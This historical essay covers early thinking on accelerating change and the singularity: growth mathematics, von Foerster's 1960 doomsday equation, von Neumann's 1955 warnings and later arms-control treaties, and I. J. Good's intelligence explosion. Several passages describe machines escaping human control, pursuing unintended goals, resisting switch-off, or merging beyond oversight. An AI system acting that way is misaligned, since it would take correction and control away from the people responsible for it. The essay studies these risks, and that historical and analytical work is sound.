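# Risks of accelerating technological change in early singularity thought

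## What the singularity meant, and how growth can reach infinity on a date

The technological singularity is a predicted period of technological change so fast or so deep that human affairs cannot continue as before. Mathematicians, engineers and novelists developed the idea between the 1950s and the 2000s. Most began from accelerating change, the claim that technological progress speeds up over time because people use each generation of tools to build the next. Some expected an end to poverty and disease, others expected wars, accidents or human extinction, and several thought the same machines could bring either result.

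John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician, wrote about the dangers of technological speed in 1955, and in 1958 his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled their conversations on the subject. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. The engineer K. Eric Drexler wrote about self-copying molecular machines in 1986, and the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote about robot successors to humanity in 1988. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, popularised the word "singularity" in essays of 1983 and 1993. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the hopeful case in books of 1999 and 2005, while the computer scientist Bill Joy argued in 2000 for abandoning some lines of research. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom began writing in the 1990s about superintelligence, an intellect that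 greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, and by 2008 both were mainly concerned with making it safe.

### One word for three claims

These writers used the word "singularity" in different senses. The earliest example in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry comes from Vinge's 1983 piece in the magazine *Omni*, where the singularity arrives when people create intelligences greater than their own. Six years later the science-fiction writer Marc Stiegler used the word for a time when technology changes so quickly that the effort to keep up overwhelms people, which doesn't require a superhuman mind. In a 2001 interview that the dictionary reprints, Vinge recalled that von Neumann had spoken to Ulam of an "essential singularity", and said that von Neumann's notion was a little different from his own. Von Neumann expected progress so advanced that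 nobody could know the outcome, while Vinge thought the fundamental cause was that technology would produce something smarter than humans.

Yudkowsky tried to clear up the confusion in a short essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), the AI research group he helped found. He sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools and described a modest core claim and a stronger one for each.

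Accelerating change is the most familiar meaning of the singularity. The modest version of the claim is that people intuitively expect the next thirty years to bring roughly as much change as the last thirty, which is too little because technological change speeds up further change. The strong version adds that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when future inventions will arrive.

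"Intelligence explosion" is Good's term for a runaway process in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still. Yudkowsky's version also includes intelligence amplification, which means raising human ability through computers, networks or biology, since people with better brains could design better brain implants. All technology has come from intelligence, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim concerns the strength of this feedback. Yudkowsky compared it to a nuclear chain reaction, whose course depends on whether each event triggers more or fewer than one further event. If every improvement leads on average to 0.9 others of the same size, the first one sets off nine more in total and the process dies out. If the figure stays at 1.1, the process continues until it reaches some physical limit.

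That number may differ between parts of the loop. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes AI that improves software, AI that improves chip design and AI that improves chip production. Training a new model is much faster than building a factory, so the software loop would be the fastest and AI would probably take it over first. But its feedback might be too weak to keep accelerating progress without the other two.

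Yudkowsky called the remaining school the event horizon. A plainer name is the prediction horizon, the point beyond which people today can forecast nothing useful. The modest claim is that a world with smarter-than-human minds would be stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim is that nobody can foresee what a superhuman mind will do, because anyone who could say exactly where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move next could play as well as Deep Blue. This argument is weaker than it looks, since a spectator who cannot guess any of the computer's moves can still predict, with some confidence, that it will beat the spectator.

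Any one of the three can hold while the other two fail. Suppose engineers improve engines, chips and medicines a little faster in every decade of the next two centuries, using only human brains. Change accelerates, no machine designs its own successor, and forecasting works rather well if the curves are smooth. Or suppose progress is flat for fifty years, and then one laboratory builds a machine good enough at AI research to improve itself. That would be an intelligence explosion without prior acceleration, and observers who knew the machine's goals might still foresee the outcome in outline, as Bostrom argued in 1998. A prediction horizon can also exist without acceleration or an intelligence explosion. Weather forecasting, for example, has long had a horizon of about two weeks.

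In *Past developments and present capabilities*, the opening chapter of his later book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom notes that history seems to contain a series of growth modes, each much faster than the one before. He puts little weight on this pattern and rests his case for taking superintelligence seriously on other grounds.

The strong claims cannot all be true. Moore's law, for example, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A forecaster who extends it past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099 assumes that the new minds will not change the trend. But the trend should steepen if they do research at the speed of electronics, and there is no basis for extending it if they are beyond all prediction. Evidence for one claim also does not easily carry over to the others. A century of falling computing costs supports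 the first, somewhat supports the second and hardly bears on the third.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

"Acceleration" is itself ambiguous, because two quite different equations fit the word and only one of them ends on a date.

In exponential growth a quantity x grows in proportion to its present size:

dx/dt = kx

The solution is x = x₀eᵏᵗ, where x₀ is the starting size. The doubling time is constant, at about 0.69/k. Money at compound interest grows this way, and so do bacteria with unlimited food. The quantity x becomes enormous, but it is finite at every future date. The curve also has no special moment at which it "takes off", and where it appears to bend depends on the scale of the graph.

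Hyperbolic growth is growth whose rate rises with size so steeply that the formula reaches infinity on a finite date. The simplest case is

dx/dt = kx²

Here the percentage growth rate is kx, so it rises as x does. Dividing both sides by x² and integrating gives 1/x = k(T − t), or

x = 1/(k(T − t))

where T is a date that the starting size and k fix between them: it lies 1/(kx₀) after the start. As t approaches T the denominator shrinks to zero and x passes every limit. Another way to see it is through doubling times. For x to double, the time remaining must halve, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before it. With T a hundred years away, the doublings take 50 years, then 25, then 12.5, and infinitely many of them fit into the century.

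The table starts both curves at 1 with k = 0.01, so both begin by growing at one per cent a year.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 75 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 90 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 100 | 2.72 | no finite value |

Any power of x above 1 on the right-hand side, not only the square, makes x reach infinity in finite time. Mathematicians call a point where a function has no finite value a singularity. The metaphor in "technological singularity" comes partly from this usage and partly from the physics of black holes.

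No physical quantity reaches infinity, so a good hyperbolic fit implies that the rule behind it must break before T. The fit does not determine whether growth will then level off, collapse, or change into something the equation does not describe. Moore's law describes exponential growth, which does not reach infinity on any date, so deriving a singularity from it requires a further mechanism.

### The doomsday equation

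In the most famous attempt to predict the date of a singularity of this kind, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) examined how the human population changes over very long periods. Their paper, *Doomsday*, appeared in the journal *Science*. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of feedback and control. Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were his students.

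They began with dN/dt = aN, where N is the number of people and a is fertility minus mortality. Biologists usually assume that a falls as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food and attract predators. Population then follows an S-shaped curve that levels off, as it does reasonably well for fruit flies in milk bottles. The three argued that in humans a might instead rise with N. People communicate, so they can form coalitions, until an entire population plays as one side in a game against nature. More people would then mean better protection and living conditions.

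Put into the equation, that assumption gives a curve of the form N = K/(T − t)ᵖ. The researchers collected 24 estimates of world population, reaching back to the time of Christ, and found the constants that fitted them best:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

An exponent of exactly 1 would give the simple hyperbola above, so the human record was almost perfectly hyperbolic. The curve typically missed the data by about 7 per cent. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have used the evidence of his own day to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon could have predicted it to within 30. The paper also includes a playful extension of the curve backwards, which places the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

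The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November, which was a Friday in 2026 and also von Foerster's birthday. The biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke. The fitted date had an error of plus or minus five and a half years.

Von Foerster and his students predicted that crowding, not famine, would kill their great-great-grandchildren: "They will be squeezed to death." They agreed with the optimists of their time about food. People had found the technology to feed themselves for a hundred generations, and von Foerster's group saw no reason why they should not do so for three more. One day before doomsday, the formula gives about 62 trillion people, or roughly two square metres of land each. As a remedy, the group proposed a "peoplo-stat", a social control that would cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level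 and keep families at a little over two children.

The formula is easy to test against real population figures, which are rounded below. Gibbs gives about 3 billion people for 1960. The United Nations, as quoted in the Czech magazine article *Slavný vědec před 60 lety stanovil konec lidstva na rok 2026* (Dotyk), counts one billion people added since 2010 and two billion since 1998, which puts the population at about 7 billion in 2010 and 6 billion in 1998.

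| Start of year | Years left to T | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 66.87 | 2.8 | about 3 |
| 2000 | 26.87 | 6.9 | a little over 6 |
| 2020 | 6.87 | 26.6 | just under 8 |

The formula gives a world population of 131 billion for the middle of 2025, which NDTV's *The World Was Supposed To End Today* (2026) compares with the actual 8.2 billion.

For about thirty years, though, the equation did well. Demographers' standard projections repeatedly came out too low in the 1960s and 1970s. The economist Javier Birchenall, whose October 2026 essay in *Science* is the subject of Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), found that the equation was consistently more accurate. If anything, its predictions were too low. The world's population passed 4 billion in 1974, when the equation gave 3.6 billion.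 A 1987 item in *Science*, which Umpleby lists among the follow-ups to the paper, was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

Accounts differ slightly on when world population fell below the predicted curve. The historian Alan MacEachern, in an essay that appeared as SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), puts this around 1993. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* has the population still above the curve in 1994. The formula and the real count both stood at about 5.6 billion at the end of 1993, when the population was just crossing from above the curve to below it. By 2000 the gap was obvious.

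The formula's failure showed in the growth rate before it showed in the total population. The formula requires growth of 1.5 per cent a year in 1960, 3.7 per cent in 2000 and 14 per cent in 2020. Actual growth peaked at about 2.3 per cent in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, and then declined. So the feedback that was supposed to drive the curve had stopped strengthening within three years of publication. The total took another thirty years to show this because it had started above the curve.

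Population growth seems to have slowed because fertility fell as contraception spread, more women gained education and paid work, and families moved to cities. The web tutorial *End of the world in 2026?* instead attributes the slowdown to finite resources, which the model neglected, but although any real population must meet a limit somewhere, shortage does not seem to have been the cause here. Cohen told Gibbs that people chose to have fewer children, and that von Foerster had not allowed for it. This criticism is a little unfair, since von Foerster had called for almost exactly that. The global birth rate is now slightly under half what it was in 1960, close to the cut he and his students recommended, and it fell without any worldwide control mechanism.

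Human biology would have kept the population from following the curve to infinity in any case. On the fitted equation, the doubling time is always about half the time left before the population becomes infinite (the paper prints 0.445, but its own formula gives 0.50), so from the spring of 2025 the world's population would have had to double in less than nine months. A pregnancy lasts about nine months, and even if every woman alive had a baby in that time, the population would grow by only about half.

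When the date came, most commentators treated the prediction as a good story about extrapolation. Birchenall argued that von Foerster had mistaken the conditions of one period for permanent ones. He pointed out that an observer in 200 BCE who extended Neolithic trends would have expected today's population by the year 1000. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, objected that Birchenall had missed the humour. Rocha had discussed the paper with von Foerster and remembers it as a provocation, meant to show that a population model with fixed conditions was hopeless and to push people into acting on growth. MacEachern also doubts that the authors expected the end of the world. But they defended their mathematics and conclusions with spirit when demographers and mathematicians wrote to *Science* to call the work absurd, so they may have taken the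 growth curve seriously even if the exact date was a joke.

The equation describes a loop with the same form as the one in singularity thought. More people produced better technology, and better technology supported more people. The second link broke when richer societies stopped turning their gains into larger families. Good and Vinge replaced von Foerster's people with machines, whose growth doesn't depend on choices about family size. The machine loop may still break for other reasons, such as a limited supply of chips or the growing difficulty of each new discovery. The population equation fit two thousand years of history well, but that fit didn't show where the loop would break.

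### The kinds of danger

The writers who worried about faster change, which is not harmful in itself, had five recurring kinds of harm in mind.

Political instability is the simplest of these risks to explain. Weapons and industries change within years, while treaties, borders and habits of diplomacy take decades to adjust, and states may stumble into war in the meantime. The risk of deliberate misuse grows as knowledge that once required a government and its factories comes within reach of a small group, or of one person with a grudge. A self-copying device or an engineered organism could also escape by accident, and the ability to multiply that made it useful would make it hard to stop.

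Loss of control over machines depends on AI. People build a system more capable than themselves, it pursues a goal they did not intend, and they can no longer correct it or switch it off. Replacement of humans is separate because it could happen peacefully, either through machines that do everything better and cost less, or through people changing themselves until little of the old species remains. Moravec looked forward to something like this and thought of the robots as humanity's children, so people disagreed from early on about whether to count replacement as a danger.

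Only some of these outcomes would be existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The outcomes also depend on different claims about the singularity. Someone who doesn't believe in an intelligence explosion can dismiss loss of control but still have good reason to fear instability, misuse and accident, because accelerating change is enough to cause them. The prediction horizon, if it is real, makes all five outcomes harder to prepare for. In its strong form, it would make preparation pointless, because nobody could tell a helpful precaution from a harmful one.

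## Von Neumann on why useful technology destabilises the world, 1955–1958

Writing in *Fortune* magazine in June 1955, von Neumann stressed the danger of political instability. The magazine had asked prominent Americans, including the politician Adlai Stevenson and Chief Justice Earl Warren, to imagine the country in 1980 for a series titled "The Fabulous Future". The series was mostly cheerful, according to Ellenberg (2025) in *Americans to Celebrate*, but von Neumann's *Can We Survive Technology?* was the exception. Von Neumann, who sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission and had worked on nuclear weapons, expected a crisis that would grow until 1980 and perhaps beyond. He did not think that accidents or human errors were the cause, so being careful would not prevent it.

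### Running out of room

Von Neumann argued that since the eighteenth century industry had made energy cheaper, control easier and communications faster, and that each improvement made the other two more effective. As a result, trade, migration, government and war could all go faster. But he thought people mostly did more in the same time rather than finishing sooner, because human reaction times and habits set the pace of most activities, and those hardly change. A general with railways, for example, moved a larger army over a larger area.

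For about 150 years this expansion made progress safer, because societies absorbed the tension new techniques caused by spreading over more territory and combining into larger political units. The expansion has to stop once the operations cover the whole earth, and von Neumann believed that by 1955 they nearly did. Technology had reached no such limit, so it would keep accelerating and causing tension with no more room to absorb it.

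Von Neumann drew his evidence from war. By 1940 even the larger countries of western Europe were too small to survive a major defeat, and only Russia had enough land to retreat into. Aircraft and better communications would soon have made Russia too small as well, even without nuclear weapons. He expected existing nations to become as fragile in war as an independent Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900. Defenders also had less and less time to respond. In an article on atomic defence he warned that having an answer to each of an enemy's fifty tricks would not be enough, because the defender would have to use the right one almost at once.

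The weak point in this argument is its assumption that people will keep setting the pace. If machines take over the decisions as well as the work, a process can speed up without spreading, and the size of the earth is no longer the main limit. Von Neumann knew of computers that performed millions of operations a second, but he treated them as tools for human planners. Faster decisions by machines would probably have strengthened his case for alarm, though for a different reason.

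### Usefulness and danger

Von Neumann thought that all technologies were beneficial, directly or indirectly, but that they also destabilised the world. Nuclear energy was his leading example. Reactors were only about fifteen years old, and most of the effort had gone into making plutonium for bombs. He expected a decade of serious industrial work to make them far cheaper. In a few decades, he thought, energy might be as free as air, and coal and oil would be used mainly as raw materials for chemicals. He also expected industry to turn chemical elements into one another on a large scale.

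Von Neumann expected automation to advance just as quickly. Computers with up to 10,000 vacuum tubes already ran for long periods with only a few errors a day or week, and he expected them to control factories and help plan economies. He estimated that the total capacity of such machines had nearly doubled every year since 1945, which comes to a thousandfold increase in a decade. *Fortune*'s editors mentioned in their introduction to von Neumann (1955) that his computer, the MANIAC, had played a key part in building the hydrogen bomb and had also improved the understanding of weather.

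Von Neumann's most surprising example was control of the climate. Dust from the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa stayed in the upper atmosphere for about three years. He calculated that if it had stayed for fifteen, it might have cooled the world by six degrees Fahrenheit, and the last ice age was only fifteen degrees colder than the present. A thin layer of coloured material on polar ice would have a warming effect, since dark surfaces absorb more sunlight. He thought that such a project would cost about as much as a railway system. The hard part was predicting the effects, but he believed that scientists would soon be able to do that too.

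Von Neumann concluded that the danger comes from technological power itself, not just from a few especially nasty inventions, because people can use the control a technique gives them for any purpose. For example, a government that could warm its own northern coast would need to understand how temperatures change across a hemisphere, and it could use the same knowledge to ruin a rival's harvests. He wrote that the more useful a technique could be, the more it could also destabilise. These new powers could also reach from any point on the earth to any other, while governments still ruled territories with borders.

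Von Neumann's claim that useful technology destabilises the world is too broad as a general rule. Vaccination and anaesthesia are extremely useful, and neither has made states less secure. The claim works best for techniques that let a few people move a great deal of energy or matter, or that act at a distance. Nuclear power and climate control plainly fit that description, and automation fits it when it directs machinery or weapons.

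### The case against bans

Von Neumann gave several reasons why banning the most dangerous useful techniques would be a "pseudosolution."

Von Neumann's technical argument was that the parts of technology and science depend on each other so closely that, in the long run, only an end to all technological progress would stop any one of them. In his experience of military secrecy, officials had worked hard to keep secret research apart from open research, but the separation lasted perhaps five years. He expected a division between useful and harmful subjects to last about ten.

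Von Neumann also thought that rivalry would break a ban on harmful techniques. These techniques are closely related to useful ones and have military value, so whoever cheats gains an advantage over everyone who complies. A world authority would have to enforce the ban everywhere and permanently, but one strong enough to do that could exist only if countries had already settled the conflicts that made the techniques dangerous. Vinge made a similar point about competition in 1993, while Joy in 2000 proposed giving up some research anyway.

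Von Neumann considered the cultural reason most important. People in industrial societies believe in invention, and he could not imagine them accepting such a restraint unless the disasters they feared had already happened. Even two world wars had not shaken that belief, and industry had recovered with particular energy in some of the places that suffered most.

The argument about rivalry is the strongest of these, but it shows only that a ban will not hold everywhere. A ban can still be worth having if it keeps a weapon out of most countries' hands. Von Neumann also overlooked the value of delay. He accepted that keeping a military secret for a few years could matter, but he required a ban to be permanent. Yet he ended the essay by asking whether societies could adjust fast enough, and a ban that held for ten years would give them ten more years to do so.

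Von Neumann preferred to end war as an instrument of national policy, but he was not hopeful about that either. The strong wish for peace in 1955 rested partly on fresh memories of the last war, and the revulsion that followed the First World War had not survived a serious political crisis twenty years later. War's greater destructiveness gave people a better practical reason to avoid it, but they had believed the same before earlier wars and still fought them.

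Von Neumann was left with day-to-day judgment, or "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". Countries would also need new political forms, but he did not describe them because first guesses about how technology changes politics are usually wrong. The human qualities required were "patience, flexibility, intelligence", and he took some comfort from humanity having come through similar tests before.

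Von Neumann's advice is modest, and he is honest about its limits, but following it is difficult. Suppose each year's decisions carry a one per cent chance of a fatal mistake. The chance of getting through seventy years is then 0.99⁷⁰, or about one half. Von Neumann may be right that there are no "automatically safe channels" for progress, but some arrangement that lowers the yearly risk would be worth more than good judgment alone.

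### The "essential singularity"

Von Neumann died of cancer in February 1957. The remark that connects him with the singularity comes from one sentence in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), a memorial article by Ulam, his friend of 25 years. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. Both made it seem that humanity was nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

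The sentence is good evidence that the two men talked about accelerating change and thought it might lead to a break in history. But it is second-hand, and Ulam did not date the conversation or make clear whether "singularity" was von Neumann's word or his own summary. He mentioned no machines and no cause beyond technology in general, and did not say whether they feared the break or welcomed it. Just before this sentence, Ulam quoted von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science and think about entirely different things, so the conversation may have concerned human interests as much as human survival.

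In mathematics, the hyperbolic curve for population rises to infinity at its singularity, whereas near an essential singularity a function of complex numbers comes as close as one likes to every possible value. If von Neumann or Ulam meant the term technically, it fits an unpredictable future better than one in which some quantity becomes infinite. But "essential" may only have been for emphasis. In notes for his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge also observed that a singularity need not involve anything infinite.

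Long before that, Vinge had quoted Ulam's sentence in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and concluded that von Neumann was still thinking of normal progress. Vinge thought that without superhuman minds, such progress would bring only a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. The *Fortune* essay supports this reading, since its computers calculate, keep accounts and control factories, but none is more intelligent than its owners. The essay is also the less drastic of the two texts, because in it von Neumann expected humanity to come through with "varying amounts of trouble".

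### The forecasts for 1980

Ulam thought his friend von Neumann had forecast the Second World War amazingly well but the years after it poorly. Von Neumann had believed another calamity was extremely likely almost immediately after the war, but none came. Ulam suspected that von Neumann took too rational a view of history, perhaps influenced by game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice he had helped found.

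The essay's forecasts had a similarly mixed record. Von Neumann gave some of them "a few decades", so 1980 is slightly early to judge those.

| Forecast in 1955 | By 1980 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors compete with coal and oil | In some countries; under a tenth of world electricity | About a tenth of world electricity |
| Energy may become free | No, and oil had just more than doubled in price | No |
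| Industry transmutes elements on a large scale | Only for nuclear fuel, weapons and isotopes | The same |
| Computers control industry and help with planning | Yes | Yes, and they do much more besides |
| People intervene in the climate on a large scale | Only local attempts to make rain | No deliberate control |
| More countries acquire nuclear weapons | Up from three to at least six | Nine |

Von Neumann was right about computers but badly wrong about the price of energy. In notes to his *Can we survive technology?*, a blogger points out that Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, had made a similar mistake in 1954, when he predicted electricity too cheap to meter.

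Von Neumann's error about energy affected his forecast about climate. Nuclear power stayed expensive, so the world went on burning coal and oil, and the carbon dioxide changed the climate unintentionally. He had suggested that carbon dioxide from industry might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit, which later temperature records show was too high for 1955. But he expected governments to make the major changes deliberately. He was closer to the truth about the general pattern, in which fuel burned in one country alters the weather in all the others.

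During the Vietnam War, the United States took small steps towards the climatic warfare von Neumann feared, seeding clouds over Southeast Asia to flood its enemy's supply routes. In 1977 governments signed a treaty against such methods.

Political units did not grow to match the technology. The United Nations had 60 members when the essay appeared and 154 at the end of 1980, mostly because European empires broke up. The great war did not come either, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That counts somewhat against von Neumann's fear that two superpowers could hardly remain in a passive balance. But it is weak evidence about how large the danger was, since a 50% chance of nuclear war by 1980 would still have left a 50% chance of avoiding it. Von Neumann had declined to say whether war would come by then.

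### Three treaties

Since 1955, governments have tried several times to do what von Neumann thought hopeless. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. The treaty has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026).

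Von Neumann was right about the technical difficulty. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to check civilian sites. Iran has enriched uranium to 60 per cent. That is well above what power stations normally need and below the roughly 90 per cent associated with weapons, as Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* explains. Iran denies seeking a bomb, but any member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may leave on three months' notice. In November 2026, Iranian members of parliament were debating whether to leave, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

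By then the United States and Israel had attacked nuclear sites in Iran that were under international inspection. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the dispute over Iran was a major reason that year's review conference failed. It was the third in a row to end without agreement.

Yet the treaty has lasted 56 years without a world government. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Some countries would have held back without a treaty, because an ally protected them or because the bomb cost too much. Inspection was also easier to accept than it would be in most industries. Nuclear plants are few and separate from the rest of the economy, so foreign inspectors learn little there about a country's other weapons or its trade secrets. The treaty is also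 narrower than the bans von Neumann had in mind, because members keep the technology and most give up only one use of it.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 fits his argument much better. Members give up biological weapons but can continue other work in biology, often with identical equipment. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* gives the example of a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. The factory around it may also hold valuable secrets unrelated to weapons. The convention still has no standing system of inspection. The Soviet Union helped to launch it and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme, the kind of cheating von Neumann expected.

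Attempts to strengthen the convention have been slow. A working group failed to agree on a final report in December 2025, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). By late August 2026 the group had reached the seventh revision of its draft, with one session left, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The similarity of the equipment is only part of the reason, since earlier talks on inspection also broke down over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls. Von Neumann's account does not fit the United States' decision in 1969, three years before the convention, to renounce its own biological weapons without waiting for its rivals. The United States already had nuclear weapons and gained little from biological ones, so rivalry gave it no strong reason to keep them.

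The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best evidence against von Neumann. It covers chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. Every country has ratified it. The list of controlled substances has grown to nearly 100, according to *Expanding the Watch* by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). WMO says their production and use have fallen by over 99 per cent. The Antarctic ozone hole of 2026 was the largest in a decade because of unusual weather, but scientists quoted in ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) estimate that it would have been one to two million square miles larger with the pollution levels of 2000.

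CFCs are a good example of a technology whose danger is inseparable from its usefulness. Manufacturers liked them because they hardly react with anything, which is also why they survive long enough to reach the ozone layer. No one could have made a safe CFC, but other chemicals could cool a refrigerator. Von Neumann overlooks the possibility that a technique can be easy to replace even when its harm cannot be removed.

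Some substitutes for the banned chemicals are powerful greenhouse gases, which governments added to the protocol in 2016. The protocol also exempts ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products. That use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, according to research described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), and the leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years. Von Neumann's point about the interdependence of technologies does apply here, but the ban still works despite the delay.

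His cultural argument holds up less well. He thought people would accept such a restraint only after disasters had destroyed their faith in technological civilisation. The ozone hole did alarm governments before they signed the Montreal Protocol, but they kept their faith in technology and turned to chemists for a substitute for CFCs. The agreement doesn't test his argument about military rivalry, because CFCs gave no army an advantage and a country that cheated could gain only a little trade.

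## I. J. Good: the machine that saves humanity or ends it, 1959–1998

Von Neumann thought of computers as tools, but other writers had already wondered how long machines would stay under human direction. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler applied Darwin's theory of evolution to machines and concluded that people were building their own successors. He expected machines to rule the world eventually and urged people to destroy them all while they could. lukeprog's timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) quotes Butler along with a 1951 lecture by the British mathematician Alan Turing. Turing thought that machines would soon outstrip humans once they began to think, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In a radio talk the same year, quoted by Wilks in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), he said that even if people kept the machines subservient by turning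 off the power "at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species.

Irving John Good had been Turing's chief statistician at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre of the Second World War. The film-maker James Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book on AI, that the two men played chess there and talked about intelligent machines. Good later argued that machines were likely to overtake people quickly because people would ask them to design other machines.

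### Utopia or extermination

Good set out the idea in a lecture at IBM in December 1958, which the company printed six months later as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Most of the lecture concerns the perceptron, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's design for a network of artificial nerve cells that would learn to recognise shapes. At the end, Good wrote that if such work succeeded, engineers could use a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, machines would take over every problem in science and technology, and nobody would need to work.

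Good thought this could lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing, therefore, was to give them "the aim of serving human beings", but he did not explain how.

Good also worried about the speed of the change. He suspected that a mechanical brain would be of little use until it neared some critical size, so people would go almost directly from having no very good machines to having a great many superb ones. He wanted more research on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because it would produce weaker results sooner, lengthening the transition and giving people a chance to adapt. He was wrong about the critical size, since computers played chess, searched documents and translated languages usefully long before any of them could design a successor. The transition has therefore been longer than he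 feared, although its last stage could still be fast.

*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) describes the route in more detail. Good thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times more but need no new principle, and one with the potential of a baby Newton would cost only a little more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. Good used "explosive" to mean only that progress would be far faster than any science had seen, which is a much weaker claim than that growth would become infinite on a particular date. A footnote cites a page in a 1951 statistics journal, so the idea may be as old as Turing's talks.

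Good expected medicine to make giant strides every month. Curing disease would cause overpopulation, and efficient robots would cause unemployment. The machines would then have to suggest political and economic remedies for "the problems created by their own existence". These changes are hard to reverse, because a society that has let machines remake its medicine and labour market needs their advice to cope with the results and has few alternatives if the advice is bad. Good assumed that the machines would be properly "motivated".

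Good also hoped that the machines would settle the rivalry between the governments that built them. If America and Russia each built one, the two machines would presumably hold a summit conference and decide to merge into one, which would be "a possible route to world government". He thought there should eventually be only one such oracle, controlled by the United Nations. Good was probably half joking, but the suggestion has a serious flaw. Either both governments agree to the merger, in which case they have already made peace, or the machines merge without permission and nobody controls them.

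### Wiener and Samuel

Between Good's lecture and his 1962 essay, two Americans argued in the journal *Science* about whether machines could escape human control. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics, rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His example was a checkers program at IBM that, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the man who had programmed it.

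Wiener accepted that people could probably understand any machine they built sooner or later, but he worried that they might understand it too late. A machine works faster than its operators think, so it may finish the job before they see what is wrong with its method. They may have a working off switch and still not know when to use it. Wiener compared them to patients with a nerve disease who have healthy muscles but cannot stand because their legs send back no information about their position.

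The harm in Wiener's examples comes from machines that follow instructions exactly. A factory programmed for maximum output fills its warehouses with bottles nobody wants, and the owner is bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A computer that has learned to fight from war games may win on points but sacrifice the country if the rules leave out what the country wants. Wiener also thought it was contradictory to want a servant who was both clever and obedient. He suspected that Romans who owned educated Greek slaves often ended up doing what the slaves wanted.

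Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. He argued that a machine has no will of its own, and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. His program had learned to play better checkers, but in his view it had not acquired any wishes of its own by doing so.

Samuel was right that skill doesn't create malice, and his reply works against stories in which a computer becomes conscious and resents its owner. But it doesn't answer Wiener well, because the bottle factory has no will either. It ruins its owner by carrying out his instruction faster than he can reconsider it. A programmer's rules may still lead to an intention that the programmer never foresaw and would have forbidden.

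Good agreed with Wiener on this point, though he did not mention the exchange. He thought the cliché that computers do only what their programmers tell them was becoming less convincing, since programs had found some proofs that were better than those their programmers would have thought of. To people who said machines cannot have motives because they feel no pleasure or pain, he replied that a homing missile behaves as if it had a motive. He added that machines might turn out to have feelings, but his argument does not depend on this, because a missile is just as dangerous to someone in its path if it has no will.

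### The argument of 1965

The intelligence explosion got its name in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The paper is mainly a theory of how brains store meaning, and the famous argument takes up a few sentences near the beginning. Written out in full, with the steps that Good left unstated, it runs as follows:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
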